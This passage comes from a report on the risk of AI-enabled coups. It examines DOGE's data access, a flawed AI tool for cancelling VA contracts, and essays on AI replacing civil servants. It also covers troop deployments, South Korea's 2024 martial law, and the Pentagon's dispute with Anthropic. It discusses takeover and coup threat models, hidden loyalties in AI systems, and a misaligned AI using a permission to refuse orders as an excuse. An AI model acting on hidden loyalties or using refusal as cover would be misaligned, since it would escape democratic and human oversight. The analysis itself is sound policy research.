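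The DOGE team's level of access to the Treasury's payment systems was disputed from the start. The Treasury told Congress on 4 February that the team had "read-only access". *Agency Breakdown Treasury Department* (2026), a timeline by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, lists under the same date a report that DOGE engineer Marko Elez had administrator rights and could write code on two of the systems.

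The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026) that one DOGE employee had access to three payment systems in January and February 2025. The employee, whose details match those of Elez, could view, copy and print data and see the source code, but had never completed the required security training. The bureau also mistakenly gave the employee temporary power to create, change and delete data in one system. GAO found no evidence of any changes, according to MeriTalk's *DOGE Access to Treasury Payment Systems Created IT Security Risks*.

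The Treasury's assurance was therefore wrong about one system, at least for a time, though the audit does not support the fear that DOGE was secretly altering payments. Someone who can copy payment records can leak them or use them against people, while the ability to alter them could let someone stop or redirect money without asking the officials responsible for releasing it.

### Personnel and health records

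OPM, the government's human resources agency, keeps records on tens of millions of current and former federal workers and job applicants. In early 2025 it gave about twenty DOGE agents access to these records. Judge Denise Cote issued an injunction that June and thought it especially unlikely that any of the agents had ever needed administrative access, according to Privacy Daily's *District Judge Rules DOGE Lacks Need for Access to OPM Data* (2025).

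On 20 October 2026 Cote ruled that OPM had broken the law. FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* reports that the government never explained why DOGE's modernisation work required personal data when earlier modernisation had not. The government argued that the case was moot because DOGE's temporary organisation had closed. Cote answered that the closure made a repeat less likely but did not rule it out, and that OPM seemed to have timed its improvements to the lawsuit's deadlines. She has not yet decided on a remedy. The plaintiffs want any copies still held by DOGE agents deleted, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

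At the Department of Health and Human Services, DOGE staff could see Medicare patients' names, Social Security numbers and clinical information. According to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*, Judge John Bates found that this access fell outside the purpose of Trump's orders on DOGE, but he wanted more information before deciding the case.

### The Social Security case

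The Social Security Administration holds Social Security numbers, bank details, medical histories and immigration records. Unions and a retirees' group sued to stop DOGE from accessing these records. Judge Ellen Hollander issued a temporary restraining order on 20 March 2025 and a preliminary injunction on 17 April. According to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down After Letting Unqualified Teenagers Rummage Through Private Sensitive*, she compared DOGE's approach to hitting a fly with a sledgehammer because the government had not explained why a handful of staff needed nearly all of the agency's data.

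In its appeal, the Social Security Administration (2025) objected that Judge Hollander was stopping its own employees from carrying out the president's priorities. On 6 June the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to suspend her injunction, in a short unsigned order that let the DOGE team use the records while the case continued. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that DOGE would get millions of people's data before any court had decided whether it was entitled to them. At a hearing in August, Hollander remarked that "the horse has left the barn".

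Later that month Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that DOGE staff had copied the Numident, the master file of people who have applied for a Social Security number, to a cloud server without following standard security protocols (FedScoop, *SSA sued by watchdog over nonresponses to DOGE-related FOIA requests*). The agency denied his allegations.

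On 16 January 2026 the Justice Department corrected evidence it had given in court. In *Bonus 203*, the law professor Steve Vladeck counts six material misstatements in that evidence, five of them from declarations by Social Security Administration (SSA) staff. Swift (2026), a lawyer for the plaintiffs, sent the corrections to the appeals court. They show that on 3 March 2025 a DOGE team member emailed an encrypted file to the Department of Homeland Security and copied in Steve Davis, a senior DOGE adviser outside the SSA. The SSA believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it cannot open the file to check. For ten days that month, team members also shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service the SSA had not approved. The SSA does not know what they shared or whether the data are still there.

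One DOGE team member searched the Numident on the morning of 24 March, four days after the restraining order. The same day, a team member sent a signed "Voter Data Agreement" to a political group that wanted to find evidence of voter fraud and overturn election results in certain states. The SSA has seen no evidence that the group received SSA data. The agency referred two matters to the office that enforces the Hatch Act, which limits political activity by federal employees.

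Luhby and Sneed (2026), in *DOGE shared Social Security data to unauthorized server, according to court filing*, call the corrections the administration's first acknowledgement that DOGE staff had mishandled Social Security data. The corrections support Borges only in part, because he had complained about a copy of the whole Numident and they describe other transfers. There is also an allegation, still unproven, that a former DOGE engineer told colleagues he had put Numident data on a thumb drive for his next employer.

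The full appeals court threw out the injunction on 10 April 2026. It held that the plaintiffs had not shown they would suffer irreparable harm without it, and noted that their original complaint challenged DOGE's access to the data but did not claim misuse. Four days later Hollander (2026) allowed them to seek evidence of what DOGE had done. The government replied in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the agency no longer had a DOGE team, so there was nothing left to decide. Hollander's *Order* (2026) rejected that motion on 26 June. More than a year after the Supreme Court restored DOGE's access, the case had not produced a final ruling on whether that access was legal.

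### Pooling data between agencies

On the day of Hollander's restraining order, Trump signed another executive order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agency heads to give full access to unclassified data to officials whom they or the president had chosen, and to remove internal rules that kept agencies from sharing it. It also directed them to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The administration reasoned that fraud is easier to find when one agency can check its records against another's, for instance to see whether it is paying someone who has died.

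Critics feared that the government would build a single file on every American. The order did not create one, but their concern soon turned to Palantir, whose software lets governments combine and search large sets of records. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the administration had spread Palantir's software across several agencies, which could make it easier to merge their data. Palantir called the report untrue, and has long said that its customers control their own data. The report and Palantir's claim about control could both be true, because the federal government is itself a customer and could use the software to combine more of its own records.

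Sooknanan (2026) wrote in *Memorandum Opinion*, a ruling in a suit over privacy and voting rights, that several agencies had together created a centralised database containing citizens' Social Security numbers and citizenship status. In her view, Congress had passed protections decades earlier to prevent exactly that.

### What DOGE did with AI

*It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) cites a February 2025 Washington Post report that DOGE had begun running sensitive government data through AI programs to analyse spending and find cuts. The General Services Administration, which handles government property and purchasing, gave 1,500 of its staff a chatbot called GSAi for tasks such as drafting emails and summarising text. One employee rated it "about as good as an intern", according to a Wired account relayed by The New American, a right-wing magazine hostile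 to the project. Wired also reported that DOGE staff were modifying AutoRIF, a program for planning layoffs, but the Pentagon built it decades ago, so it is a poor example of modern AI.

Other uses were only plans. *AI in Government*, a September 2025 essay by Schneier and Sanders, describes an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" that was supposed to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hoped AI and other automation would speed up disability claims, which took 130 days on average. A small pilot had processed 3 per cent of recent claims in under 30 days, and officials wanted to raise that share to 30 per cent and then higher.

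The larger fears were about what DOGE might do next. An official tracking DOGE told the Post that it ultimately aimed to replace "the human workforce with machines", and critics worried that civil servants would have to use Musk's chatbot, Grok.

### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

DOGE used its best-documented AI program to choose contracts for the VA to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and interviewed its author, Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care. He started on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He was in a hurry because an executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000.

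The program gave an OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words, and made two passes. On the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. On the second, it used the same text to classify the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. He instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag diversity programmes, "soft services" and work that VA staff could easily do themselves. The instructions left most of these terms vague and did not explain which contracts federal law required. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it.

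The model performed poorly. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices as too far removed from patient care. One contract paid for maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model marked every field for that contract "not found", treated the work as probably administrative, and recommended cancelling it. ProPublica's analysis of the instructions suggests why the model tended to flag too much, since the only clarifications made in response to past errors addressed cases where it had flagged too little.

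The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia passed the list to VA employees and says that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA says that its contracting experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and it defended the exercise as a "commonsense precedent". ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA later cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The VA might have cancelled the same contracts without the tool.

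It is hard to tell how effective the human review was. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited their response to 255 characters. A reviewer under those conditions could easily miss a mistake in a list that looked reliable. Lavingia himself said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

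### The argument about officials who can refuse

Two essays had argued that DOGE's use of AI threatened democracy well before the details of the VA tool came out. In *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, published on 9 February, Salvaggio (2025) described a coup already under way "cubicle by cubicle". The second essay, by Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, appeared in the *Atlantic* the next day.

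Salvaggio thinks that AI is most useful to politicians as an excuse. Someone who wants to close an office can say that AI will do its work, and people then argue about how the AI would do it instead of whether the office should close. The AI only has to look like a plausible replacement until the officials have gone. They take their knowledge of the institution with them, and whoever writes the system prompt can then direct the institution to any purpose. Even if the system fails, the companies that understand it gain power because the government will depend on them. Salvaggio thinks the first sign that the coup is complete would be an automated system taking over spending decisions that belong to Congress.

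Schneier and Sanders point out that a president's order often has no real effect until civil servants change what they do. Civil servants slow sudden change because there are many of them, they use their own judgement, and they mostly outlast presidents. If AI agents did their work, a leader could change the government's behaviour all at once by swapping the AI or rewriting its rules. The leader could redirect welfare benefits from one group to another, or choose whom immigration officers investigate, by changing a single prompt. Schneier and Sanders don't think this has to end badly, since a newly elected government could also carry out its voters' wishes faster. They note that the Biden administration had disclosed more than 2,000 AI applications in development.

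The essays reach similar conclusions from nearly opposite assumptions about the technology. Schneier and Sanders's argument depends on AI being able to do officials' jobs, because otherwise giving orders to the software would change very little. Salvaggio expects AI to do those jobs badly. Evidence that the tools of 2025 were weak therefore makes the danger Schneier and Sanders describe seem less imminent, but it barely weakens Salvaggio's argument.

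### How the argument fared

The government had good reasons to give DOGE some access to its data. It pays large sums by mistake or to fraudsters, many of its systems are old, and a president who promised to cut waste has some claim to the information needed to find it. But these reasons do not explain why DOGE's access was so broad. Judges Hollander and Cote both asked why so few people needed so much personal data, and neither found a good answer.

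DOGE claimed to have saved about $215 billion, far short of Musk's $2 trillion target, and analysts doubted even the $215 billion, according to WTOP News' *The true impact of the Trump administration's efforts to gut the federal* (2026). Mansfield, in *More than a year after Elon Musk's departure, DOGE formally shuts down*, cites a USA Today review that found the government had already paid for 30 per cent of the contracts DOGE ended. Schneier and Sanders concluded in their September essay that DOGE had also produced few examples of successful automation.

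More than 260,000 employees left the government in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement. People, rather than AI, made most of these cuts, and AI did not replace the Treasury official who lost his job after refusing DOGE. Several agencies later found that they had cut too far and tried to restore their staff. This fits poorly with Salvaggio's expectation that AI would fill in for the missing officials long enough to make their loss permanent. The VA tool fits his account better, because it made hurried cuts look as if they were based on analysis and made responsibility for them harder to trace.

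His test for a completed coup was not met. In June 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told a House subcommittee that Congress had passed many of the reductions DOGE found. The administration also withheld money without Congress's approval, but human officials made those decisions.

Salvaggio admitted that his scenario assumed a passive public, a compliant bureaucracy, an inactive Congress and a way around the courts. This was too pessimistic, since unions sued within weeks and judges ruled against DOGE several times. But the courts were slow. Cote's final ruling came twenty months after the unions sued, by which time many DOGE agents had left the government. In July 2026 another judge allowed a suit over Treasury and OPM data, also filed in February 2025, to go ahead, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access to Treasury, OPM*. Even after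 ordering an agency to cut off access, a court cannot easily find data that has already been copied outside the agency.

DOGE faded before its closing date. Musk left in May 2025, and that November the head of OPM said that DOGE "doesn't exist", though he added that its principles were still alive. By 2026 what remained of it worked mostly on government technology and public services. The temporary organisation closed on schedule on 4 July, and Vought said there were no plans for a closing report. Several of its leaders have moved into permanent government jobs. The order that created DOGE ended only the temporary organisation, not the renamed U.S. DOGE Service.

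### Two meanings of "AI coup"

Salvaggio and Forethought use the word "coup" for very different things. Forethought's scenario requires AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and becomes more likely as AI improves. Salvaggio describes a shift of authority from Congress and the civil service to the White House and its technology suppliers, which by the usual definitions is closer to democratic backsliding than to a coup. This shift needs only ordinary software and a political claim about efficiency, and it depends on people overestimating AI.

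The two also disagree about warnings of catastrophe. Salvaggio thinks talk of AI as an "existential risk" helps the companies, because it persuades legislators that only a technical elite can control such a dangerous technology. Forethought takes such risks seriously, and worries partly that this elite might keep the control for itself.

Schneier and Sanders's argument is closer to Forethought's. A civil service of AI agents that changed course whenever a leader edited their instructions would have what Forethought calls singular loyalty, though in benefit offices and tax departments rather than in an army. Such a system could help with an executive coup, but a sudden seizure of power would still require soldiers or machines to replace them.

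DOGE had unusual access to data, but it did not have exclusive access to AI or a model with hidden loyalties. Lavingia's model was older than those on public sale, and its mistakes came from bad instructions and missing pages. The Social Security case also shows how little an agency may know about what insiders are doing. The SSA first learned of the voter agreement in November 2025, about eight months after a member of its own DOGE team had signed it. If colleagues can miss a signed document for that long, they could plausibly miss a small change to an AI system's training, which would be much harder to recognise.

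## Troops in American cities and the prospect of automated forces

A leader who wanted to hold power illegally would need soldiers as well as officials. In 2025, American courts heard several disputes about when a president may use soldiers at home. President Trump sent troops to Los Angeles and Washington over local objections and tried to do the same in Portland and Chicago. He gave ordinary reasons, such as protecting immigration officers and fighting crime, and none of the deployments was an attempt to overturn the constitution. They are relevant to AI-enabled coups because they show how much a domestic deployment still depends on what human soldiers, their commanders and their lawyers are willing to do.

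### Four cities

Each state has a National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers who normally answer to the governor. A president can sometimes federalize the Guard, which means taking command of it. Washington, D.C., is not a state, and its Guard always answers to the president.

| City | Start | Troops | Ground claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | June 2025 | 4,000 Guard members, about 700 Marines | Section 12406 | Appeals court ruled the call-up unlawful, October 2026 |
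| Washington | August 2025 | About 2,900 in October 2026, down from about 5,000 that summer | President's command of the capital's Guard | Troops still there in October 2026, appeal undecided |
| Portland | September 2025 | 200 Guard members | Section 12406 | Permanent injunction against the deployment |
| Chicago | October 2025 | 300 Illinois Guard members, others from Texas | Section 12406 | Supreme Court refused to allow the deployment |

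Section 12406 lets a president federalize the Guard when there is an invasion or rebellion, when there is danger of either, or when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". Presidents had hardly ever used it. It appealed to the administration's lawyers because it seemed to let the president command the Guard without invoking the Insurrection Act, a much stronger law that is politically harder to use.

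Trump called up the National Guard in Los Angeles after protests, some of them violent, against immigration raids. Judge Charles Breyer quickly ruled the call-up illegal, but three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let it continue. They said courts owed the president a "great level of deference". According to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026), this deference left judges very little power to test his reasons.

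In August, Breyer held a trial on whether the soldiers' activities had broken the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which forbids the military to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Superiors had told the troops that a "constitutional exception" allowed them to control crowds and traffic around federal officers. Breyer found no such exception and ruled that the administration had broken the act. Major General Scott Sherman, who had commanded the troops, testified that after he objected to the timing of an immigration operation in a public park, a senior Border Patrol official questioned his loyalty to the country.

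In Portland, Judge Karin Immergut blocked the deployment, but another Ninth Circuit panel suspended her order, relying on the Los Angeles precedent and partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. Immergut issued a permanent injunction in November. KLCC's *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard* (2026) reports that the government dropped its appeal with little more than a single sentence. The court then dismissed the appeal, leaving her injunction in place, according to EIN Presswire's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Issues Statement on Dismissal of Federal Appeal*.

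In Washington, Judge Jia Cobb ruled in November 2025 that the president may protect federal property but may not use the Guard for general crime control or bring in other states' troops for it. An appeals panel suspended her order in December, saying that Trump might well have "a unique power" over the Guard in the capital, so the troops stayed. When a panel heard the appeal in October 2026, its judges began by asking whether his power had any limits. By then the Defense Department had extended the mission to January 2029 and the government had signed a $292 million contract for the troops' apartments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court judges question the government about Trump's DC National Guard deployment* (2026). The administration credits the troops with reducing crime, which was already falling when they arrived.

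### What "regular forces" means

The Illinois case went to the Supreme Court. Two lower courts had rejected the claim that the Chicago protests were a rebellion or threatened to become one (GBH, 2025). A judge's order had kept the Guard off the city's streets since 9 October. Until then, the argument had mostly been about how violent the protests were and how far judges should trust the president's account of them.

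The justices decided the case on the meaning of "regular forces," which both sides had treated as settled. Everyone except Judge April Perry in Chicago had assumed the term meant civilian officers such as immigration agents. She read it as meaning the standing army. According to Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois*, Georgetown law professor Marty Lederman filed a brief that supported her reading with the history of the 1908 statute. Legislators at the time thought the state militias were badly led and prone to bloodshed, so they wanted presidents to turn to professional soldiers first.

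On 23 December 2025 the Court voted 6–3 against Trump. Five justices reasoned that if "regular forces" means the military, a president must be unable to execute the laws with the military before he can call up the Guard. They said this condition probably applies only where the military could lawfully execute the laws, which the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 normally forbids. The government claimed an inherent power to use troops to protect federal staff and buildings, and said the act did not apply because such protection did not count as executing the laws. The justices answered that, if so, protection could hardly justify a call-up under a statute about executing the laws.

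The Supreme Court opinions in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) also contain serious objections. Justice Alito complained in dissent that Illinois had given up the winning argument in the lower courts and that the majority had revived it for the state. Justice Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result, imagined a mob about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and the army too far away. He wrote that even then, the majority's reading would presumably bar the president from using section 12406. He also warned that presidents might respond to the ruling by sending regular troops instead. The administration had told the Court that regular troops were worse suited to the job, quoting a retired general who said they have "an aggressive mindset".

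Trump withdrew the federalized National Guard troops from Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago but promised that they would return, "perhaps in a much different and stronger form". The Supreme Court did not rule on the Insurrection Act, or on whether judges may review a president's findings of fact.

The Ninth Circuit returned to the Los Angeles case on 23 October 2026 and held 2–1 that the original National Guard call-up had been unlawful. The majority decided that Trump's claim of a rebellion fell outside any "range of honest judgment", because a rebellion means a violent, armed and organised rising against the government as a whole. One Trump appointee joined the majority. According to Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*, the dissenter, another Trump appointee, thought the panel should not have ruled because the administration wanted to drop its appeal.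 Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers the ruling important for future emergencies, though it had little immediate effect because the troops had left months earlier.

The courts did limit the president's power, and he withdrew the troops when he lost. But by then he had been able to use them in Los Angeles for about six months. A coup could be over in a night, so a ruling that took as long would come too late to stop it.

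### Dismissed officers and a video about unlawful orders

When courts are too slow, the remaining legal check is inside the armed forces. Under military law, American soldiers must obey lawful orders and may presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. In doubtful cases a commander asks a judge advocate, a military lawyer.

On 21 February 2025, Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's most senior military officer. The same evening, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the Navy's highest-ranking officer and the Air Force's second-highest, and announced that he was replacing the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He later said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to a president's orders.

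Presidents may choose their senior commanders, and earlier presidents also dismissed generals. Civilian control of the military depends on that power. Dismissing military lawyers raises a different concern, because part of their job is to tell commanders when an order is illegal. A lawyer whose predecessor was dismissed as a roadblock has a reason to keep quiet. Three days before the dismissals, Trump had also signed the order making the attorney general's reading of the law binding on federal employees, which gave the department's civilian lawyers less room to disagree too.

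In November six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, released a video telling service members that they can refuse illegal orders. They described the law correctly but named no illegal order, and the administration accused them of encouraging troops to defy lawful ones. Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by DEATH". The Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain still subject to military law. In January 2026 Hegseth censured him and moved to reduce his retirement rank. In February a grand jury refused to indict the six, and a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly, finding that it probably violated his freedom of speech.

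Even so, the dispute may have left soldiers less sure about refusing illegal orders. In Singh's theory of coups, each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. An officer who has watched the government pursue a senator for restating the rule may expect less support from colleagues if he ever applies it.

### South Korea, December 2024

Soldiers in South Korea, an established democracy, recently received orders of this kind. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which controlled the legislature, of working against the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly.

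Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so the outcome depended on whether 151 of the 300 members could reach the chamber before soldiers cleared it.

Police blocked the Assembly's gates, let legislators through for a while, and then blocked them again, so many legislators climbed the fence. Special forces were coming by helicopter, but an officer at the command that controls Seoul's airspace delayed their clearance for about forty minutes because he did not know what the flights were for. When the soldiers arrived, some broke windows to enter the building, and staff resisted them with stacked furniture and fire extinguishers. The soldiers were armed but did not fire. At about one in the morning, all 190 legislators present voted to end martial law. Yoon complied about three and a half hours later.

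Testimony at Yoon's impeachment trial and in the criminal courts explained some of the delay. Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag people out. Kwak did not do so. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun said his superior had ordered him to remove legislators, and he had told approaching reinforcements not to cross a bridge. Counterintelligence officers ordered to take the election commission's servers consulted their own lawyers, who objected, and some teams waited at roadside rest stops instead of going in. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove legislators.

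On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office. The court credited the citizens who had resisted and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. In February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

Several top commanders cooperated and troops entered the parliament, so this was not a mass refusal. Yoon had also planned badly, announcing martial law before his forces were in position. A more competent plotter with the same soldiers might have reached the chamber before the legislators.

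### The same night with machines

Obedient machines would have changed some of these steps much more than others. An automated airspace system that treated the president's authority as sufficient would have cleared the helicopters at once, saving forty minutes, more than a quarter of the time between the declaration and the vote. Robots in the corridors would have had no reluctance to push past parliamentary staff. Kwak and Cho could still have refused, but a president able to instruct the machines directly would not have needed them.

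The legislators' vote ended martial law in practice because officers and police accepted it. If Yoon had deployed machines that obeyed only him, the legislators would still have climbed the fence and their vote would have had the same legal force, but the machines would have kept enforcing martial law until he told them to stop.

Most of the people who slowed the operation did so by asking for clarification, waiting, or driving slowly, and never declared that their orders were illegal. A soldier can do this without being certain of the law or openly joining a mutiny, and he can deny it afterwards. It would be hard to build the same behaviour into a machine, because an army that noticed delays in its robots' responses would treat them as a fault and repair it.

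A carefully built machine might also have done better than the humans. South Korea's constitution lets martial law alter the powers of the executive and the courts, but not those of the legislature. The ban on the Assembly was therefore plainly unlawful, and a system that refused clearly illegal orders could have refused to board the helicopters. The kind of machine a country gets depends on who orders it and who builds it.

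### AI companies and the armed forces

The companies that might one day build such systems formed closer ties with the American military in 2025. On 13 June, while the Guard was in Los Angeles, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Their unit, Detachment 201, gives the Army part-time advice on technology.

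The commissions gave the executives no troops to command. The obvious worry was a conflict of interest, since their companies sell to the government or hope to. The Army said it would keep the executives away from decisions that affected their employers.

In July the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI, having agreed a similar one with OpenAI the month before. The money was for developing AI tools for national security, including agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. The sums were small by the standards of defence spending, and buying from four companies was safer than relying on one. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that two companies that trained their systems separately could have them audit each other for secret loyalties, and that one company's AI might operate a military robot while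 another's could shut it down.

The arrangement broke down with Anthropic. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's model Claude already ran on classified networks, and the company accepted nearly all military uses, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models of the time were too unreliable for such weapons. He also argued that AI surveillance could assemble scattered, legally available data into a picture of anyone's life, which lawmakers had not foreseen.

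The Pentagon replied that it had no plans to do either, that the law already governed both, and that a supplier could not have a veto over military operations. This position has some merit, since voters did not choose Amodei and needing a software company's permission during a war would be a real problem for a general.

Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. Shortly before it passed, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It accepted all lawful uses but said the contract still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued in March, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures, finding that the government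 had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute. The two rulings left Anthropic barred from new defence contracts but able to work with other agencies while the litigation continued.

The dispute was partly about singular loyalty, though neither side used the term. A contract for "any lawful use" limits the customer less than it appears to, because in practice the customer's own lawyers decide what is lawful, and Hegseth had replaced the most senior of them. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company can publicly resist a government, but the government found another supplier the same day.

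### Whom should a military AI obey?

American soldiers today would probably refuse to help with a coup. Davidson told AXRP that Trump had already met friction when he wanted the military's help against protests. He said that once machines replace soldiers, the machines' loyalties are "up for grabs".

The blog Astral Codex Ten argues that military AI should be able to refuse orders because the alternatives are dangerous or impractical. If the machines obey the president alone, he can stage a coup whenever he likes. Requiring joint approval from the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would let those few people rule as an oligarchy. Voters could in principle approve every order with personal digital keys, but nobody is likely to build such a system. The blog concludes that AI soldiers would have to believe in democracy, as human soldiers do now.

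The paper admits that letting machines disobey orders gives them final control of the state, and compares this to the trust countries already place in soldiers. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because soldiers have different doubts, while identical machines would all share any mistaken idea of democracy. Researchers who fear AI takeover have a further reason to worry, since a misaligned system could use its permission to disobey as an excuse.

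The rulings of 2025 raise a more practical objection, which is that a military AI ordered to follow the law may not be able to tell what the law requires. When Trump called up the California Guard, Breyer said the call-up was illegal, but the Ninth Circuit then let it proceed. Six months later the Supreme Court adopted an interpretation that neither side had been arguing, and the Ninth Circuit reversed itself after sixteen months. Davidson suggested that an AI could act as it predicts the Supreme Court would rule, assuming the justices were acting in good faith, but in June 2025 very few lawyers would have predicted the right answer for the right reason. An AI could also get the facts wrong. In Portland, it might have relied on the same false data as the appeals judges.

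Refusal can also lead to deaths. In Kavanaugh's example of the mob outside the courthouse, an AI force that applied the majority's reading of section 12406 might refuse to deploy while people died. An enemy could exploit the same caution by giving a system false evidence that its orders were illegal.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different objection with Davidson, that a country whose machines always enforce existing law might be too stable. The United States began with an illegal rebellion, which perfectly law-abiding armies would have prevented. Davidson conceded much of this. He wondered what automated forces should do if California declared independence with wide public support but no legal right, and pointed out that a government that automates its army has to answer such questions in advance, even if it never discusses them. Today such a crisis would be decided by a power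 struggle among people who could still change their minds.

These objections are strong against a machine that enforces its own reading of every statute, but much weaker against one that refuses only orders to commit obvious crimes, such as arresting legislators. Human soldiers already have a duty to refuse such orders, and that duty would have covered the worst orders in Seoul without settling the meaning of "regular forces". Refusing only obvious crimes would not stop a leader who takes a series of legally arguable steps. Davidson's suggestion that military systems should report to many different people seems more useful in that case, because several commanders would have to cooperate. Someone would also still have to decide which acts to forbid, which may be difficult, since a company and a government could not agree on two of them in 2026.

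### What machines could do in 2025

No army in 2025 had a machine that could do an infantry soldier's job. The most advanced use of military robots was in Ukraine, where cheap drones caused a large share of the casualties. Some could steer themselves through the last part of an attack after jamming cut the radio link, but a person had usually chosen the target. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. Human operators controlled those machines remotely, and other soldiers had to repair, arm and transport them.

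The US military's Replicator programme aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but reportedly delivered hundreds. Pentagon policy allowed autonomous weapons if their design let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The military also used language models such as Claude to help with analysis, planning and paperwork.

Policing a city would be harder for a machine than much of what drones do in war. The Guard members in Los Angeles stood outside buildings, moved among crowds and dealt with angry people, most of whom were doing nothing illegal. In 2025, a leader could not have bought robots to do that work. Drones that could watch or attack a crowd were available, but they still needed people to fly them.

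## Proposals for a national AGI project

In Forethought's story about Dr Reeves, the plotter does not need an army at first because he already runs the country's only frontier AI project. The United States had no such project in 2025, but influential people wanted one, and officials repeatedly compared their AI plans to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A national AGI project is a state-led or state-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Several plans that borrowed the Manhattan Project's name were not AGI projects. The risk of a coup from each plan depends on who would pay for it and who would control the resulting systems.

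### The Commission's recommendation

The most prominent proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on 19 November 2024, was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task".

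They wanted Congress to give the executive branch funding and broad authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that lets the government make suppliers fill its orders before other customers'. If chips were scarce, the companies the government chose would gain a large advantage over the rest.

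The commissioners gave their reasons in the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). They argued that being first brings an advantage in some technologies, and that the country leading in them would shift the balance of power in its favour. They described the United States and China as "neck-and-neck" across critical technologies overall, but within AI they put the United States ahead in models, advanced chips and total computing power. Their key findings describe Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some for military use, but no Chinese programme aimed at AGI.

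That is weak evidence of a race to AGI. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who suggested the project, told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that the country had fallen behind. This precaution is sensible up to a point, but the same reasoning would justify almost any project against almost any rival.

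All twelve commissioners, from both parties, approved the report, which gave it some political weight. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to investigate and report on the security implications of trade with China. Its recommendations are "for congressional consideration" and have no legal force. Congress did not create the programme in 2025.

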